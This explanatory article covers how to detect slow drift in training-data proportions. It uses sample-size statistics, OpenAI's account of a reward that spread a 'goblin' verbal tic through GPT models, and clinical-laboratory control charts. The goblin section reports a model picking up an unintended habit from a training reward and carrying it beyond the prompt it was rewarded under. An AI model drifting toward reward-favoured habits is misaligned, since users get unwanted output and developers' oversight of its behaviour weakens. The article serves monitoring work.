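# Detecting slow drift in AI training data when every example looks acceptable

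## What a reviewer of single examples cannot see

A machine-learning model learns from a collection of examples called its training corpus. A language model's corpus consists mostly of documents and conversations, while an image classifier's consists of labeled pictures. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a corpus of about 10.6 trillion tokens, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. That corpus includes web pages, source code, mathematics and synthetic data, which is written by a model rather than collected from people or the world. Synthetic data has become a substantial source of examples. Greco, Mulepati and colleagues (2026) estimate in *NeMo Data Designer* that a single tool for producing it, from the chip maker NVIDIA, has helped generate about 10 trillion tokens.

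The distribution of a corpus is how often each kind of example occurs in it. A few common kinds usually make up most of the corpus, and the rare kinds form the tail. A corpus of medical questions might contain forty thousand about back pain and nine about a hereditary enzyme disorder.

Drift is a gradual change in the distribution of training data from one batch to the next or from one generation to the next, where a generation is one round of training a model and using its output as data for the next model. It can happen without anyone intending it, such as when a developer replaces the model that writes the synthetic examples, tightens a filter, or loses access to a website that used to supply a tenth of the text. Value drift is a change in the attitudes, preferences or stances in the examples, such as how readily answers defer to the user. Drift can occur even when every example, old or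 new, would pass inspection.

### How developers inspect data

Developers curate training data by choosing, filtering and ranking examples before training. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, lists the usual stages: removing near-duplicates, discarding incoherent text using a reference model, checking formats by rule, and scoring examples with a judge model. All of these except removing near-duplicates are per-sample review, in which a person or a program looks at each example alone and accepts or rejects it.

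In *FineInstructions* (2026), a small judge model grades each pair of instruction and answer from 1 to 5, and the pairs that score 4 or 5 go into the corpus. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes filtering on a larger scale, in the web text that the Allen Institute for AI prepared for its open language models. Rules on length, symbols, repetition, spam and language cut 252.6 billion documents to 38.8 billion. Removing duplicates left 9.7 billion, and a classifier then gave each of those a quality score. *DataOrchestra* (2026) goes further, with a system that picks a separate series of cleaning steps for each document.

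People read far less of the data than programs do. To build a filter for health advice, *Backprompting* (2025) sorted its synthetic examples into clusters and labelled two random examples from each cluster by hand. The automatic labels were right at least 87.5% of the time in every dataset. The NVIDIA tool's preview step has a similar purpose. The user generates a few records, reads them and corrects the instructions before running the full job.

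Checking examples one at a time catches faults within a single example, such as spam, broken code and wrong labels, but it doesn't show how often each kind of example occurs in the collection.

### Acceptance rules leave proportions free

Examples of kind $x$ make up a share $p(x)$ of the corpus. A rule that accepts or rejects each kind on its merits requires $p(x) = 0$ for every rejected kind and places no other condition on $p$, so the corpus still passes however the proportions of the accepted kinds change.

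A dataset might contain 10,000 polite, correct replies from a customer-service assistant, 200 of which decline a request. If other good replies replace 150 of those refusals over several batches, refusals fall from 2% of the dataset to 0.5%, but a reviewer who reads every reply individually finds nothing to reject. A stricter threshold does not help, because it reduces the range of acceptable replies without controlling how common each kind is.

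Someone who reads five hundred replies in a row will notice the same joke turning up repeatedly, which is a good reason to let people read data in bulk. She notices it by remembering earlier replies and comparing them with later ones, a step that per-sample review leaves out. But she has no count and no earlier figure to compare it with, so she will probably miss a joke's rise from 2% to 3% of replies.

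Developers routinely reweight their data. Between the pool of data for Olmo 3 and the final training mix, the share of tokens from web pages with mathematics rose from about 0.4% to 2.6%, and the share from computer code rose from 1.5% to 6.9%. The developers did this largely by repeating some accepted documents and leaving out others. In *Olmix*, Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026) trained models of one billion parameters on 100 billion tokens from 64 domains of text, once in the domains' natural proportions and once in optimised proportions. The optimised mix improved results on test tasks by about 12% and needed only a third as many training steps to reach the same performance. This shows that proportions alone can change a model considerably, but it gives no estimate of the harm from an accidental shift, because the experiment deliberately searched for a better mix.

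Over time, image generators have produced better individual pictures but worse training sets. In *When Pretty Isn't Useful*, Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues (2026) had thirteen open generators, released between 2022 and 2025, each produce pictures of 200 kinds of object. They trained a standard classifier on each generator's pictures and tested it on real photographs. A classifier trained on real photographs got 73.0% right, compared with 45.5% for one trained on pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.5, a 2022 generator, and 9.9% for one trained on pictures from Qwen-Image, a 2025 generator.

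Yet the newer generators follow instructions better and make more polished pictures, and classifiers trained on real photographs mostly recognised those pictures easily. Much of the problem was that the pictures varied too little. When the prompt was only the object's name, many generators produced a narrow set of attractive scenes. Adamkiewicz and colleagues measured this variety by coverage, the fraction of real photographs with at least one generated picture close to them. Coverage and accuracy on real photographs tended to rise together.

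The experiment involved more than drift in proportions. The generators also got fine texture wrong, which is a defect in individual pictures even if people rarely notice it. The decline varied between models, and using detailed captions as prompts recovered some of the lost variety.

High scores for individual documents also don't show whether a text corpus is varied. *It's All Training* (2026) describes a language model trained only on synthetic text. That text averaged 2.23 on a classifier that rates educational value from 0 to 5, while Common Corpus, a collection of human-written text, averaged 1.49. The synthetic corpus may well be varied too, but an average over 100 documents is no evidence either way. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) names the general situation in which a system fails while every measurement in use looks normal. It cites another researcher's study in which accuracy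 stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 over five rounds of evaluation while the diversity of the outputs fell by a factor of 6.5.

### Weak evidence that adds up

*Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) points out that looking for a shift with only one new example reduces to anomaly detection, which means deciding whether that example is unusual. If a kind of example that has always made up 2% of a corpus grows to 3%, each example of that kind looks no more unusual than before. Each example still carries a little evidence of the shift, and the amount is easy to calculate.

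Suppose 2% of the answers in a corpus used to end with a joke, and someone suspects the rate is now 3%. The likelihood ratio of an observation is its probability if the suspicion is right, divided by its probability if nothing has changed. This ratio is 0.03/0.02, or 1.5, for an answer that ends with a joke, and 0.97/0.98, or about 0.99, for one that doesn't. Starting from even odds, one joke moves the odds to 3 to 2 in favor of the suspicion, which is too little evidence to justify rejecting anything.

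Likelihood ratios from independent examples multiply, so their logarithms add. The average logarithm per example, when the suspicion is right, is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the new distribution and the old:

$$D = 0.03 \ln\frac{0.03}{0.02} + 0.97 \ln\frac{0.97}{0.98} \approx 0.0022 \text{ nats}$$

The divergence is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. It is measured here in nats, the unit of evidence when using natural logarithms. Getting from even odds to 20 to 1 takes $\ln 20$, or about 3 nats. At 0.0022 nats per example, that requires about 1,350 examples, which would contain about 40 jokes instead of the usual 27. This is an average, and even if the rate has risen to 3%, about one sample in eight of this size will fit the old rate better.

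A conventional statistical test asks for guarantees against two kinds of error. A false alarm is an alarm when nothing has changed. Power is the probability of an alarm when a change of a given size has happened. NIST's *Sample sizes required*, a page in the US standards institute's statistics handbook, gives the number of examples that a one-sided test needs, where "one-sided" means that the test looks for a change in one direction only:

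$$N \ge \frac{(a\,s_0 + b\,s_1)^2}{(p_1 - p_0)^2}, \qquad s_i = \sqrt{p_i(1-p_i)}$$

Here $p_0$ is the old rate and $p_1$ the new one, while $s_0$ and $s_1$ measure the chance variation in a single example at each rate. The multipliers $a$ and $b$ come from the normal curve, with $a$ equal to 1.645 for a false-alarm rate of 5% and $b$ equal to 0.842 for a power of 80%. The first term in the numerator is the margin that keeps chance variation from setting off the alarm, and the second is the extra margin needed to detect a real change four times out of five. The number of examples needed is inversely proportional to the square of the change, so a change half as large needs roughly four times as many.

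| Old rate | New rate | Examples needed | Expected count at old rate | Expected count at new rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 69 | 7 | 14 |
| 2% | 3% | 1,400 | 28 | 42 |
| 2% | 2.5% | 5,200 | 104 | 130 |
| 2% | 2.1% | 123,000 | 2,460 | 2,583 |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 20,000 | 20 | 10 |

The sample size needed to detect a shift does not depend on the size of the corpus. To notice that a kind of example has fallen from 0.1% to 0.05% of the corpus, a developer needs a random sample of about 20,000 documents, whether the corpus has a million documents or 9.7 billion, like the Olmo 3 web collection. That sample is small by the standards of corpus building, but far larger than anyone reads in a spot check.

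The fourth row of the table shows why slow drift is hard to detect. A rate that rises by a tenth of a percentage point per batch looks almost unchanged from one batch to the next, but after ten batches it has gone from 2% to 3%. Detecting the drift therefore depends heavily on which earlier data serve as the baseline, a choice that clinical laboratories have had to make for decades.

For the tail, the rule of three gives a quick estimate. If a random sample of $n$ contains no examples of some kind, then with 95% confidence their true rate is below about $3/n$. (The 3 is again $\ln 20$, because at a rate of $3/n$ the chance of seeing none is about 1 in 20.) So a reviewer who reads 300 examples and finds no cases of a rare disease can conclude only that such cases make up less than 1% of the corpus. If their proper share is 0.1%, a sample of 300 from a sound corpus will contain none about three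 times out of four.

Real monitoring needs larger samples than the table suggests. The formula assumes the developer already knows the old rate. If the developer has to estimate that too, detecting the rise from 2% to 3% takes about 3,000 examples from each batch. The formula also assumes the examples are independent, but fifty synthetic answers to variants of one prompt may provide little more information than one.

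Counting errors do more harm when the trait is rare. Suppose a program finds every example of a trait that appears in 0.1% of the data, but also wrongly flags 1% of the other examples. Most of the examples it flags are mistakes, so detecting that the trait has become half as common takes around 270,000 examples instead of 20,000.

A developer who watches 1,000 traits, each at a 5% false-alarm rate, should expect 50 alarms when nothing has changed. Rabanser and colleagues use the standard conservative remedy, the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted false-alarm rate by the number of tests. At the resulting 0.005% per trait, detecting the rise from 2% to 3% takes roughly 4,700 examples, compared with 1,400 for a single trait. Repeating the checks over time causes the same problem. Twenty independent monthly tests at 5% have a 64% chance of at least one false alarm.

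### Has it changed, how, and does it matter

Some developers already check whole batches. *CASTLE* (2026) describes a pipeline that writes artificial search queries every day. It computes the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the length distributions of the day's queries and an original seed set, and holds any batch above a threshold for human review. *Micius-Flash* (2026) reports checks on the spread of topics and difficulty as well as on the quality of each question and answer. Greco and colleagues warn that filtering can itself unbalance a dataset, and advise auditing rejected records as well as accepted ones.

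These measures are sensible, but each covers only properties someone chose in advance. If queries stop mentioning wheelchair access but keep their usual lengths, a check on length will miss the change.

It helps to separate three questions, as Rabanser and colleagues do for data that reach a model in use: whether the distribution has changed, how it has changed, and whether the change is harmful. A test can detect a change without showing what kind it is or whether it does harm. Rabanser and colleagues note that distributions shift constantly in practice, often without harm.

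Some drift is also wanted. Chen and colleagues write that while building three versions of Olmo, they repeatedly added, removed, revised and split datasets, and recomputed the mix as they went. Any competent test would correctly detect drift after each of those revisions.

A statistically significant change can still be unimportant. With ten million examples, a test at the 5% significance level will almost always detect a rise from 2% to 2.02%. Finding out whether a change matters requires looking at its effect on a model. Rabanser and colleagues suggest picking out the examples that look most typical of the new data, obtaining correct labels for them, and checking whether the existing model gets them right. For a training corpus, it is more direct to train many small models on different proportions of data and compare the results, as Chen and colleagues do when choosing a mix.

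## OpenAI's goblins: a harmless word that became too common

In November 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5.1, a new version of the language model behind ChatGPT, and users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar. The company searched ChatGPT's responses for verbal tics and found that use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%. The model had started putting small creatures into its metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (April 2026) traces the habit to a reward used in training.

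A reviewer reading one response at a time would have had no reason to object. OpenAI describes a single "little goblin" as harmless or even charming. The percentages are relative, and the Ghanaian news site MyJoyOnline pointed out that such large increases may involve only a small number of responses.

### How a style carried a word with it

ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and one option was "Nerdy". Choosing it placed a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions, before the conversation. The prompt told the model to be a playful, "unapologetically nerdy" mentor and to undercut pretension through playful language.

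OpenAI taught the model this style by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several responses to a task, a scoring system gives each one a reward, and training makes responses like the high scorers more likely. Some of the high-scoring playful responses happened to mention goblins, so the model learned to mention goblins as well as to be playful. OpenAI then used some of the model's responses for supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate examples. This made the model even more likely to use the word, so the next batch of responses would contain more goblins and could start the cycle again.

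To check the first step, OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare responses to the same task with and without "goblin" or "gremlin". The Nerdy reward tended to score the responses with these words higher in 76.2% of the datasets audited. If the words had made no difference to the score, the figure should have been near half. The percentage doesn't show how much higher the scores were, and the responses with these words were probably more playful in other ways too. The reward may have favored the playful style as a whole rather than the words themselves.

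Human judges can have a similar effect. *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) identified 32 words that Meta's Llama model used considerably more after training on human feedback. In an experiment, people preferred texts containing more of these words.

A slight preference can make a word much more common if it acts repeatedly. Suppose a response with a goblin is 10% more likely to survive each round of selection than one without. While the word is rare, each round multiplies its rate by about 1.1, and nobody looking at that round's selections would see anything odd. After eleven rounds, the word is $1.1^{11} \approx 2.85$ times as common, slightly more than the rise OpenAI measured in November.

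OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, a later model, and found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". It also found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons used in the same way. Such a search can't show how much of the habit came from fine-tuning and how much from the original reward.

### Evidence that the habit spread

The reward applied only when the model was responding under the Nerdy prompt, but the model also mentioned goblins without that prompt. OpenAI tracked mentions of the creatures during training, and the rates with and without the prompt rose by nearly the same proportion. GPT-5.5 mentioned them more often than GPT-5.4 did, even though OpenAI never offered the Nerdy personality with GPT-5.5.

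In the finished product, though, the change in goblin mentions varied widely by personality. PC Gamer's *'Where the goblins came from'* reports OpenAI's comparison of GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.2, in which mentions rose by 3,881% under Nerdy, 737% under Quirky, 265% under Friendly and 64% under the default personality, but fell under Efficient and Professional. Instructions to be efficient or professional may discourage metaphors of any kind, which would hide the habit without removing it. The 64% rise under the default is more informative, since those users had not asked for a nerdy or quirky assistant.

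OpenAI concluded that the evidence "suggests" transfer from the Nerdy training, and that level of confidence seems about right. A firmer answer would require training the same model twice, once with the Nerdy reward and once without, and OpenAI reported no such experiment.

Leakage of this kind is common but hard to predict. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), which studies how far behavior learned under one prompt extends to others, cites the OpenAI case as an example of broad leakage. It also cites experiments in which describing a trait in the training prompt made it less likely to appear elsewhere. The Nerdy prompt described playfulness in some detail but didn't mention goblins, which may be why they spread to other prompts, though nobody has tested this.

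### How people noticed

The November check included "goblin" and "gremlin" because a safety researcher had seen a few of each and asked to add them. Without that request, an investigation into overfamiliar language could easily have missed both. Even then, the measured rise did not look especially alarming to OpenAI. The company found the cause only after it launched GPT-5.4, when employees and users noticed a much larger increase.

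In March 2026, about four months after the habit was first measured, OpenAI began to fix it by retiring the Nerdy personality. It also removed the reward that favored creatures, and it filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone knew the cause. Employees noticed the goblins as soon as they began testing that model in Codex, and OpenAI added an instruction not to mention goblins, raccoons, pigeons or other creatures unless they were clearly relevant.

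The habit may have started before the November comparison. Ace Linguist (2026), a language blog, dates the first frequent mentions of goblins and gremlins in its author's chats to late March 2025, more than seven months before GPT-5.1. One person's chats are weak evidence, but OpenAI also acknowledges that the pattern may have started earlier. If it did, the baseline for the 175% rise already included part of the drift.

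Outsiders who tried to reproduce the habit mostly failed. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, a post written after the Codex instruction attracted attention online, put a few short questions to five GPT models, ten times each. GPT-5.5 answered "giraffe" every time it was asked for a creature beginning with G, and it never mentioned goblins when asked what it would like to discuss about fantasy and adventure. The post took this as evidence against the theory that the habit came from training on feedback, but OpenAI's account soon showed that the theory was broadly correct.

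Ten responses were too few to settle the matter. If a word appears in 1 response in 10,000, ten responses have a 0.1% chance of containing it. The questions were also unsuitable, because the habit appeared in metaphors about other subjects, and an answer that only names an animal has no room for a metaphor. The same post mentions better evidence from Arena, a website where people compare models. Arena had plotted the use of creature words in its own traffic, and the plot showed the increase across successive GPT models.

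The fixes did not immediately stop ChatGPT from mentioning goblins. TidBITS's *ChatGPT’s Goblin Obsession Evades OpenAI’s Fixes* (May 2026) described a long conversation about a slide presentation in which ChatGPT warned that one option "may summon the filesystem goblin".

### Splitting the responses by personality

What led OpenAI to the cause was a simple breakdown of where the goblins occurred. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of its goblin mentions. Per response, that makes mentions about 78 times as frequent under Nerdy as under everything else:

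$$\frac{66.7/2.5}{33.3/97.5} \approx 78$$

OpenAI reasoned that the word would have spread more evenly if the model had picked up a fashion from the internet. The investigators could use the concentration to choose which of the many rewards to examine first, but it didn't prove that the reward was at fault, since a prompt asking for playful language could produce more goblins by itself.

Splitting the data also makes a local change easier to detect, because the overall rate dilutes it. Suppose every personality started with goblins in 1 response in 10,000, and the rate under Nerdy then rose by 3,881%, or about 40-fold, while the others stayed the same. The overall rate would not quite double. Detecting that increase with 80% power and a 5% false-alarm rate takes about 85,000 responses. Within Nerdy, about 400 responses are enough, and even one that mentions goblins is reason for an alarm.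 A random sample of 16,000 responses would include about 400 from Nerdy.

This works only if the developer has recorded where each response came from. The same applies to a training corpus, where useful labels might include the website, the model that wrote a synthetic example, the prompt it was given, and the reward or filter that selected the example. Once fine-tuning examples from different personalities are mixed without labels, the source of a tic is much harder to find. Splitting the data also won't help if the cause is unrelated to the recorded labels.

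### What a routine check would need

OpenAI found the rise by counting one word that somebody had suggested. A routine monitor would have to count every word, since nobody could have known to watch for goblins.

If, as before, we assume the word used to appear in 1 response in 10,000, a 175% rise takes it to 2.75 in 10,000. If months of logs have established the old rate reliably, a test of this word alone needs about 30,000 responses, by the sample-size formula used earlier for jokes. About 3 of those responses would contain "goblin" at the old rate, and about 8 at the new one.

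Now suppose the monitor tests 50,000 words at once. The Bonferroni correction then leaves each word a false-alarm rate of one in a million. In the formula, the multiplier for false alarms rises from 1.645 to 4.753:

$$N \approx \frac{(4.753 \times 0.0100 + 0.842 \times 0.0166)^2}{(0.000175)^2} \approx 123{,}000$$

Testing 50,000 times as many words takes only about four times as many responses, because the tail of the normal curve falls so quickly that a far stricter standard raises the threshold only moderately.

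For rare words, though, the normal curve is a poor approximation. Their counts follow a Poisson distribution, which describes how many times a rare event happens when each opportunity is independent. It has a heavier upper tail than the normal curve. At 120,000 responses, the normal approximation would set the alarm at 29 mentions when 12 were expected. Under the Poisson distribution, the chance of reaching 29 by luck is about 23 in a million, so if all 50,000 words were this common, the monitor would raise about one false alarm at every check. Raising the threshold to 33 mentions fixes that but cuts the power to about 52%, and restoring the power requires a larger sample.

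| Words tested | False-alarm rate per word | Responses, normal approximation | Responses, exact Poisson | Expected at old rate | Alarm at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 30,000 | 37,000 | 3.7 | 8 mentions |
| 50,000 | 0.0001% | 123,000 | 160,000 | 16 | 39 mentions |

A company with ChatGPT's traffic can easily collect 160,000 responses. In separate work on measuring misbehavior, OpenAI estimated how often it occurred in production from at least around 200,000 conversations per model. An AI judge graded those conversations on 19 predefined categories of misalignment and safety problems. Samples of that size would have been large enough to detect the rise in "goblin" if someone had also counted words.

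Some existing searches for overused words are too small to detect a rise in a rare word. *Antislop* (2025) takes 2,000 pieces of creative writing from a model and compares the frequency of each word and phrase with its frequency in human writing. This method finds extreme habits. The name "Elara" appeared about 85,000 times as often in the stories of one Google model, Gemma 3 12B, as in the human texts. But a word found in 1 response in 10,000 would appear in an average of 0.2 responses in a sample of that size, and in 0.55 after a 175% rise. Human writing does have one advantage over last month's model as a baseline, because it doesn't include the model's own drift.

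Detecting smaller changes takes far more data. From the same assumed starting rate, the 52% rise in "gremlin" would take about 270,000 responses to detect if that word were tested alone, and over 1.2 million if 50,000 words were tested together. If five creature words are equally common and rise equally, counting them together takes only about a fifth as many responses as counting one. But it is hard to know which words to group before anyone has noticed the habit.

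Splitting by personality is still worthwhile even though it multiplies the number of tests. If the monitor tracks 50,000 words in each of six personalities, it could detect the 40-fold rise in the example above with about 2,000 Nerdy responses, which would take a random sample of about 80,000 responses to collect. Without the split, it would need a sample of at least 370,000.

### The frog problem

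OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for mentions of other creatures and found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate, because good answers to questions about frogs contain the word.

The same is true of most words that become more common. A product launch brings in a new name, an election brings in "ballot", and "goblin" presumably becomes more common around Halloween. With a large enough sample, a monitor will detect all of these changes. The Bonferroni correction won't prevent this, because it limits false alarms only for words whose rates have stayed the same. If the rates of 2% of the 50,000 words have really changed, a sensitive monitor could correctly flag 1,000 words, including "goblin".

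Comparing how the old and new models answer the same questions would shorten the list. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes a way to do this, although its purpose is to predict misbehavior. OpenAI takes recent conversations, removes the old model's last response and has a new model write a replacement. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*, when a type of misbehavior became significantly more or less common between models, this simulation predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for standard tests. Counting words in the old and new responses would remove changes caused by what users were asking about, and could reveal a tic before release. Words that increased because the developers deliberately changed the model would remain on the list.

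Users' reactions can also help set priorities. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) described using reasoning models to find unknown kinds of misbehavior from how users respond. This method suits mistakes that annoy people, but it probably works less well for a word that users find charming, at least until they tire of it. In November, users' complaints were about overfamiliarity in general.

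The remaining words have to be read in context. Twenty responses containing "frog" would probably show that users had asked about frogs, while twenty containing "goblin" would show goblins appearing in unrelated answers, such as advice about spreadsheets. Checking 1,000 words this way means reading 20,000 responses, which is too many for a person but reasonable for a model. People still have to judge how much is too much, and in November the people at OpenAI had a correct measurement of the rise but saw little cause for concern.

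## Clinical laboratories: catching slow drift when every result looks normal

Hospital laboratories measure substances in blood with automated analyzers. An analyzer can drift. For example, a new lot of reagent may react slightly more strongly than the last, which makes every result a little too high. Staff can't detect this from any single result, because a reading of 75 is as believable as a reading of 70.

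Laboratories traditionally check for errors by running a control sample of known concentration at set times. *Moving average procedures as an additional tool for real-time analytical quality control* describes two weaknesses of this method. An error that starts between two control runs goes unnoticed until the next run, and manufactured control material may not behave like patients' blood.

Patient-based real-time quality control uses patients' own results to monitor a test between control samples. The laboratory keeps a running average of recent results and investigates when the average leaves its usual range. One patient can have a high value for many medical reasons, but a sudden rise in the average of several dozen patients rarely has a medical cause. The method costs little because the laboratory already has the data. *Comparison of EWMA, MA, and MQ Under a Unified PBRTQC Framework*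 reports that it can sometimes reveal a change of reagent lot earlier than control samples do.

The number of patient results needed to detect an error depends on how much results vary among healthy and sick people. *Integrating moving average control procedures into the risk-based quality control plan* gives figures for small laboratories, using the largest error that quality standards allow for each test. Sodium varies little between people, and the median number of results needed to detect an upward error was 7. For creatinine, a waste product that the kidneys clear from the blood, the median was 86, and the slowest detection took 360 results.

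### An error added to a year of creatinine results

Wei, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Two-Tier Patient-Based Real-Time Quality Control Program*, tested the method on 384,730 creatinine results from a Beijing hospital with three identical analyzers. They set up their monitors using data from the earlier months of 2025, then added artificial errors to one analyzer's results from the last four months. Each day, the errors started at a random time and continued until the end of the day.

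The smallest error was 5.28 micromoles per liter. In the departments where kidney function was mostly normal, half of all results fell between 58 and 83, so the error was far too small to make any one result look odd. Individual results there had a standard deviation of 32, about six times the error. The running average had a standard deviation of only about 5, so the same error shifted it by about one standard deviation.

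Wei and colleagues compared two monitors. The traditional one averaged one analyzer's results from the whole hospital. The second divided that average by another analyzer's, which canceled some of the variation between patients because the two analyzers tested nearly the same stream of patients. The second monitor also left out departments such as nephrology and intensive care, where creatinine is often very high.

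| Error added | Monitor | Median patients before first alarm | Results with the error that raised an alarm | Results without it that raised an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.28 | One analyzer, whole hospital | 34 | 7% | 6% |
| 5.28 | Ratio of two analyzers | 20 | 29% | 12% |
| Rising from 0 to 10.56 | One analyzer, whole hospital | 59 | 8% | 7% |
| Rising from 0 to 10.56 | Ratio of two analyzers | 30 | 29% | 13% |
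| 10.56 | One analyzer, whole hospital | 20 | 27% | 7% |
| 10.56 | Ratio of two analyzers | 8 | 70% | 28% |

The patient counts in the third column make detection look faster than it was. With the smallest error, the traditional monitor raised alarms almost as often on good results as on bad ones, so many of its detections after 34 patients were probably false alarms that happened to occur while the error was present. The gradual error took longer to detect than the sudden error of 5.28, even though it grew to twice that size by the end of the day.

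A third monitor left out the same departments but tracked one analyzer instead of the ratio between two. With the smallest error, it raised alarms on 16% of bad results and 5% of good ones, or about 3 to 1. The figure was 1.1 to 1 for the traditional monitor and 2.5 to 1 for the two-analyzer monitor. Leaving out those departments made the alarms more trustworthy, while comparing analyzers made them faster but added false ones. The two-analyzer monitor also can't detect a bad reagent lot that raises both analyzers' results by the same proportion, because the ratio doesn't change.

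### When the patients change

A running average can also move because the mix of patients changes. Jiang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Time-of-Day-Associated Variation in Serum CO2 Patient-Result Distribution*, found this in 168,957 measurements of carbon dioxide in blood, which doctors use to check a patient's acid balance. Patients on the wards supplied 76% of the samples at quieter times but 29% between 10 a.m. and 1 p.m., when more came from emergency patients and outpatients. The average rose from 23.0 to 23.6 millimoles per liter.

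With one set of limits for the whole day, that small rise increased the false-alarm rate from 0.062% at quieter times to 0.955% at the peak. Jiang and colleagues then set wider limits for the peak hours, which cut the false-alarm rate there to 0.069% but raised the average number of patients needed to detect a 12% error from 109 to 236. They chose the peak hours using the same data on which they tested the new limits, so the improvement may be smaller elsewhere. They also could not tell how much of the small rise came from the patients and how much from the handling of samples.

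A change in the patient mix can cancel out an analyzer error as well as look like one. If the analyzer had begun reading 0.6 too low at 10 a.m., the average would have stayed at 23.0.

### Three control charts

Statisticians call a monitor of this kind a control chart. Each new measurement, or reading, goes onto the chart after subtracting the normal mean $\mu_0$ and dividing by the normal standard deviation $\sigma_0$:

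$$x_t = \frac{\text{reading}_t - \mu_0}{\sigma_0}$$

The Shewhart chart is the simplest. It raises an alarm when a single reading is more than three standard deviations from the mean, that is, when $|x_t| > 3$. It uses only the current reading and ignores all earlier ones.

The exponentially weighted moving average, or EWMA, keeps a running average in which older readings count for less and less:

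$$z_t = \lambda x_t + (1-\lambda) z_{t-1}, \qquad \text{alarm if } |z_t| > L\sqrt{\frac{\lambda}{2-\lambda}}$$

The weight $\lambda$ is the newest reading's share of the average, and the square root is the standard deviation of the average once the chart has been running for a while. With $\lambda = 0.2$ and $L = 2.938$, the alarm threshold is 0.98, compared with 3 for a single reading. Wei and colleagues used a smaller weight, 0.049, for the whole-hospital monitor.

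The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, adds up the evidence for a change:

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + x_t - k), \qquad \text{alarm if } S_t > h$$

Subtracting the allowance $k$ from each reading makes the sum tend to fall when nothing has changed. The sum can't go below zero, so a long stable period doesn't build up a negative total that would delay detection of a later change. This formula detects only rises, so a second sum with the sign of $x_t$ reversed is needed to detect falls.

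A textbook chapter, *Chapter 6 Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, gives an example with fifteen simulated readings that have a standard deviation of 5. After the seventh reading, the mean jumps from 50 to about 56.5, but every reading stays inside the Shewhart limits of 35 and 65. The CUSUM, with $k = 0.5$ and $h = 5$, is 0.14 at the seventh reading and then rises to 1.59, 2.99, 4.35, 4.98 and 5.91. It exceeds $h$, which triggers the alarm, at the twelfth reading, the fifth since the jump.

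Two numbers describe how well a chart works. The average run length is the average number of readings before a false alarm, and the detection delay is the number of readings between a change and the alarm. For a Shewhart chart, both follow from the normal curve. A normal reading falls outside three standard deviations with probability 0.0027, so the average run length is $1/0.0027 \approx 370$. If readings rise by half a standard deviation, that probability becomes 0.0064 and the average delay is 155. The other charts need numerical methods, and their figures below come from the same textbook chapter and from *XCHART Statement*, a documentation page for the statistics software SAS.

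| Shift in the mean | Shewhart, 3 SD | EWMA, $\lambda=0.2$ | CUSUM, $k=0.5$, $h=5$ | CUSUM, $k=0.25$, $h=8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (run length) | 370 | 465 | 465 | 368 |
| 0.5 SD (delay) | 155 | 40 | 38 | 29 |
| 1 SD | 44 | 10.4 | 10.4 | 11.4 |
| 2 SD | 6.3 | 3.7 | 4.0 | 5.2 |
| 3 SD | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.6 | 3.5 |

The CUSUM figures are for two sums running together, one for rises and one for falls. The upward sum alone gives a false alarm about once every 931 readings and still takes 38 readings to detect a rise of half a standard deviation.

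Charts that combine current and past results are far better at detecting small shifts. The last CUSUM has almost the same average run length as the Shewhart chart when there is no shift, but detects a half-standard-deviation shift in less than a fifth of the time. The Shewhart chart is best only for large, sudden errors, so laboratories and factories can sensibly run it alongside a CUSUM.

The best allowance is half the shift the laboratory most wants to catch, so $k = 0.5$ suits a shift of one standard deviation. If the shift is exactly 0.5 standard deviations, the allowance cancels it on average, and the sum reaches the threshold only by chance.

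The tables assume that readings are independent and normally distributed, which isn't quite true of patients' results. When Jiang and colleagues first tried an EWMA on their carbon dioxide data, it gave false alarms 31% of the time at quieter hours and 48% at the peak, and they went back to a plain moving average. A developer should run any chart on old, stable data to measure its actual false-alarm rate before relying on it.

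### How long a sudden change takes to detect

The likelihood ratios used earlier to weigh the evidence about jokes also explain how a CUSUM works. For a normally distributed reading and a suspected rise of $\delta$ standard deviations, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio is $\delta(x_t - \delta/2)$. A CUSUM with $k = \delta/2$ adds up these logarithms, each divided by $\delta$, and resets to zero whenever the total falls below zero. The survey *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021) explains that the logarithms are negative on average before the change and positive on average after it.

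After the change, each reading adds an average amount of evidence equal to the Kullback-Leibler divergence $D$, which is $\delta^2/2$ for this kind of shift. A long average run length $\gamma$ requires a high threshold, because chance alone sometimes produces misleading evidence. Evidence of $b$ nats arises by chance with a probability of roughly $e^{-b}$, so the threshold has to be about $\ln \gamma$. Dividing the evidence needed by the evidence per reading gives the delay:

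$$\text{delay} \approx \frac{\ln \gamma}{D}$$

*Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of Gary Lorden's work, recounts his 1971 proof that no detector can do better than this in the limit of very long run lengths. The delay depends weakly on the run length and strongly on the size of the change. For a shift of half a standard deviation, $D$ is 0.125, and making false alarms ten times rarer adds about 18 readings to the delay. Halving the shift quadruples the delay.

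At ordinary run lengths, the rule overestimates the delay. An upward CUSUM with $k = 0.25$ and $h = 8$ goes 737 readings between false alarms. For a half-standard-deviation shift, the rule gives a detection delay of 53 readings, but the SAS table gives 29. The rule leaves out a constant that matters less as the run length grows. It is better for comparing situations than for predicting exact delays.

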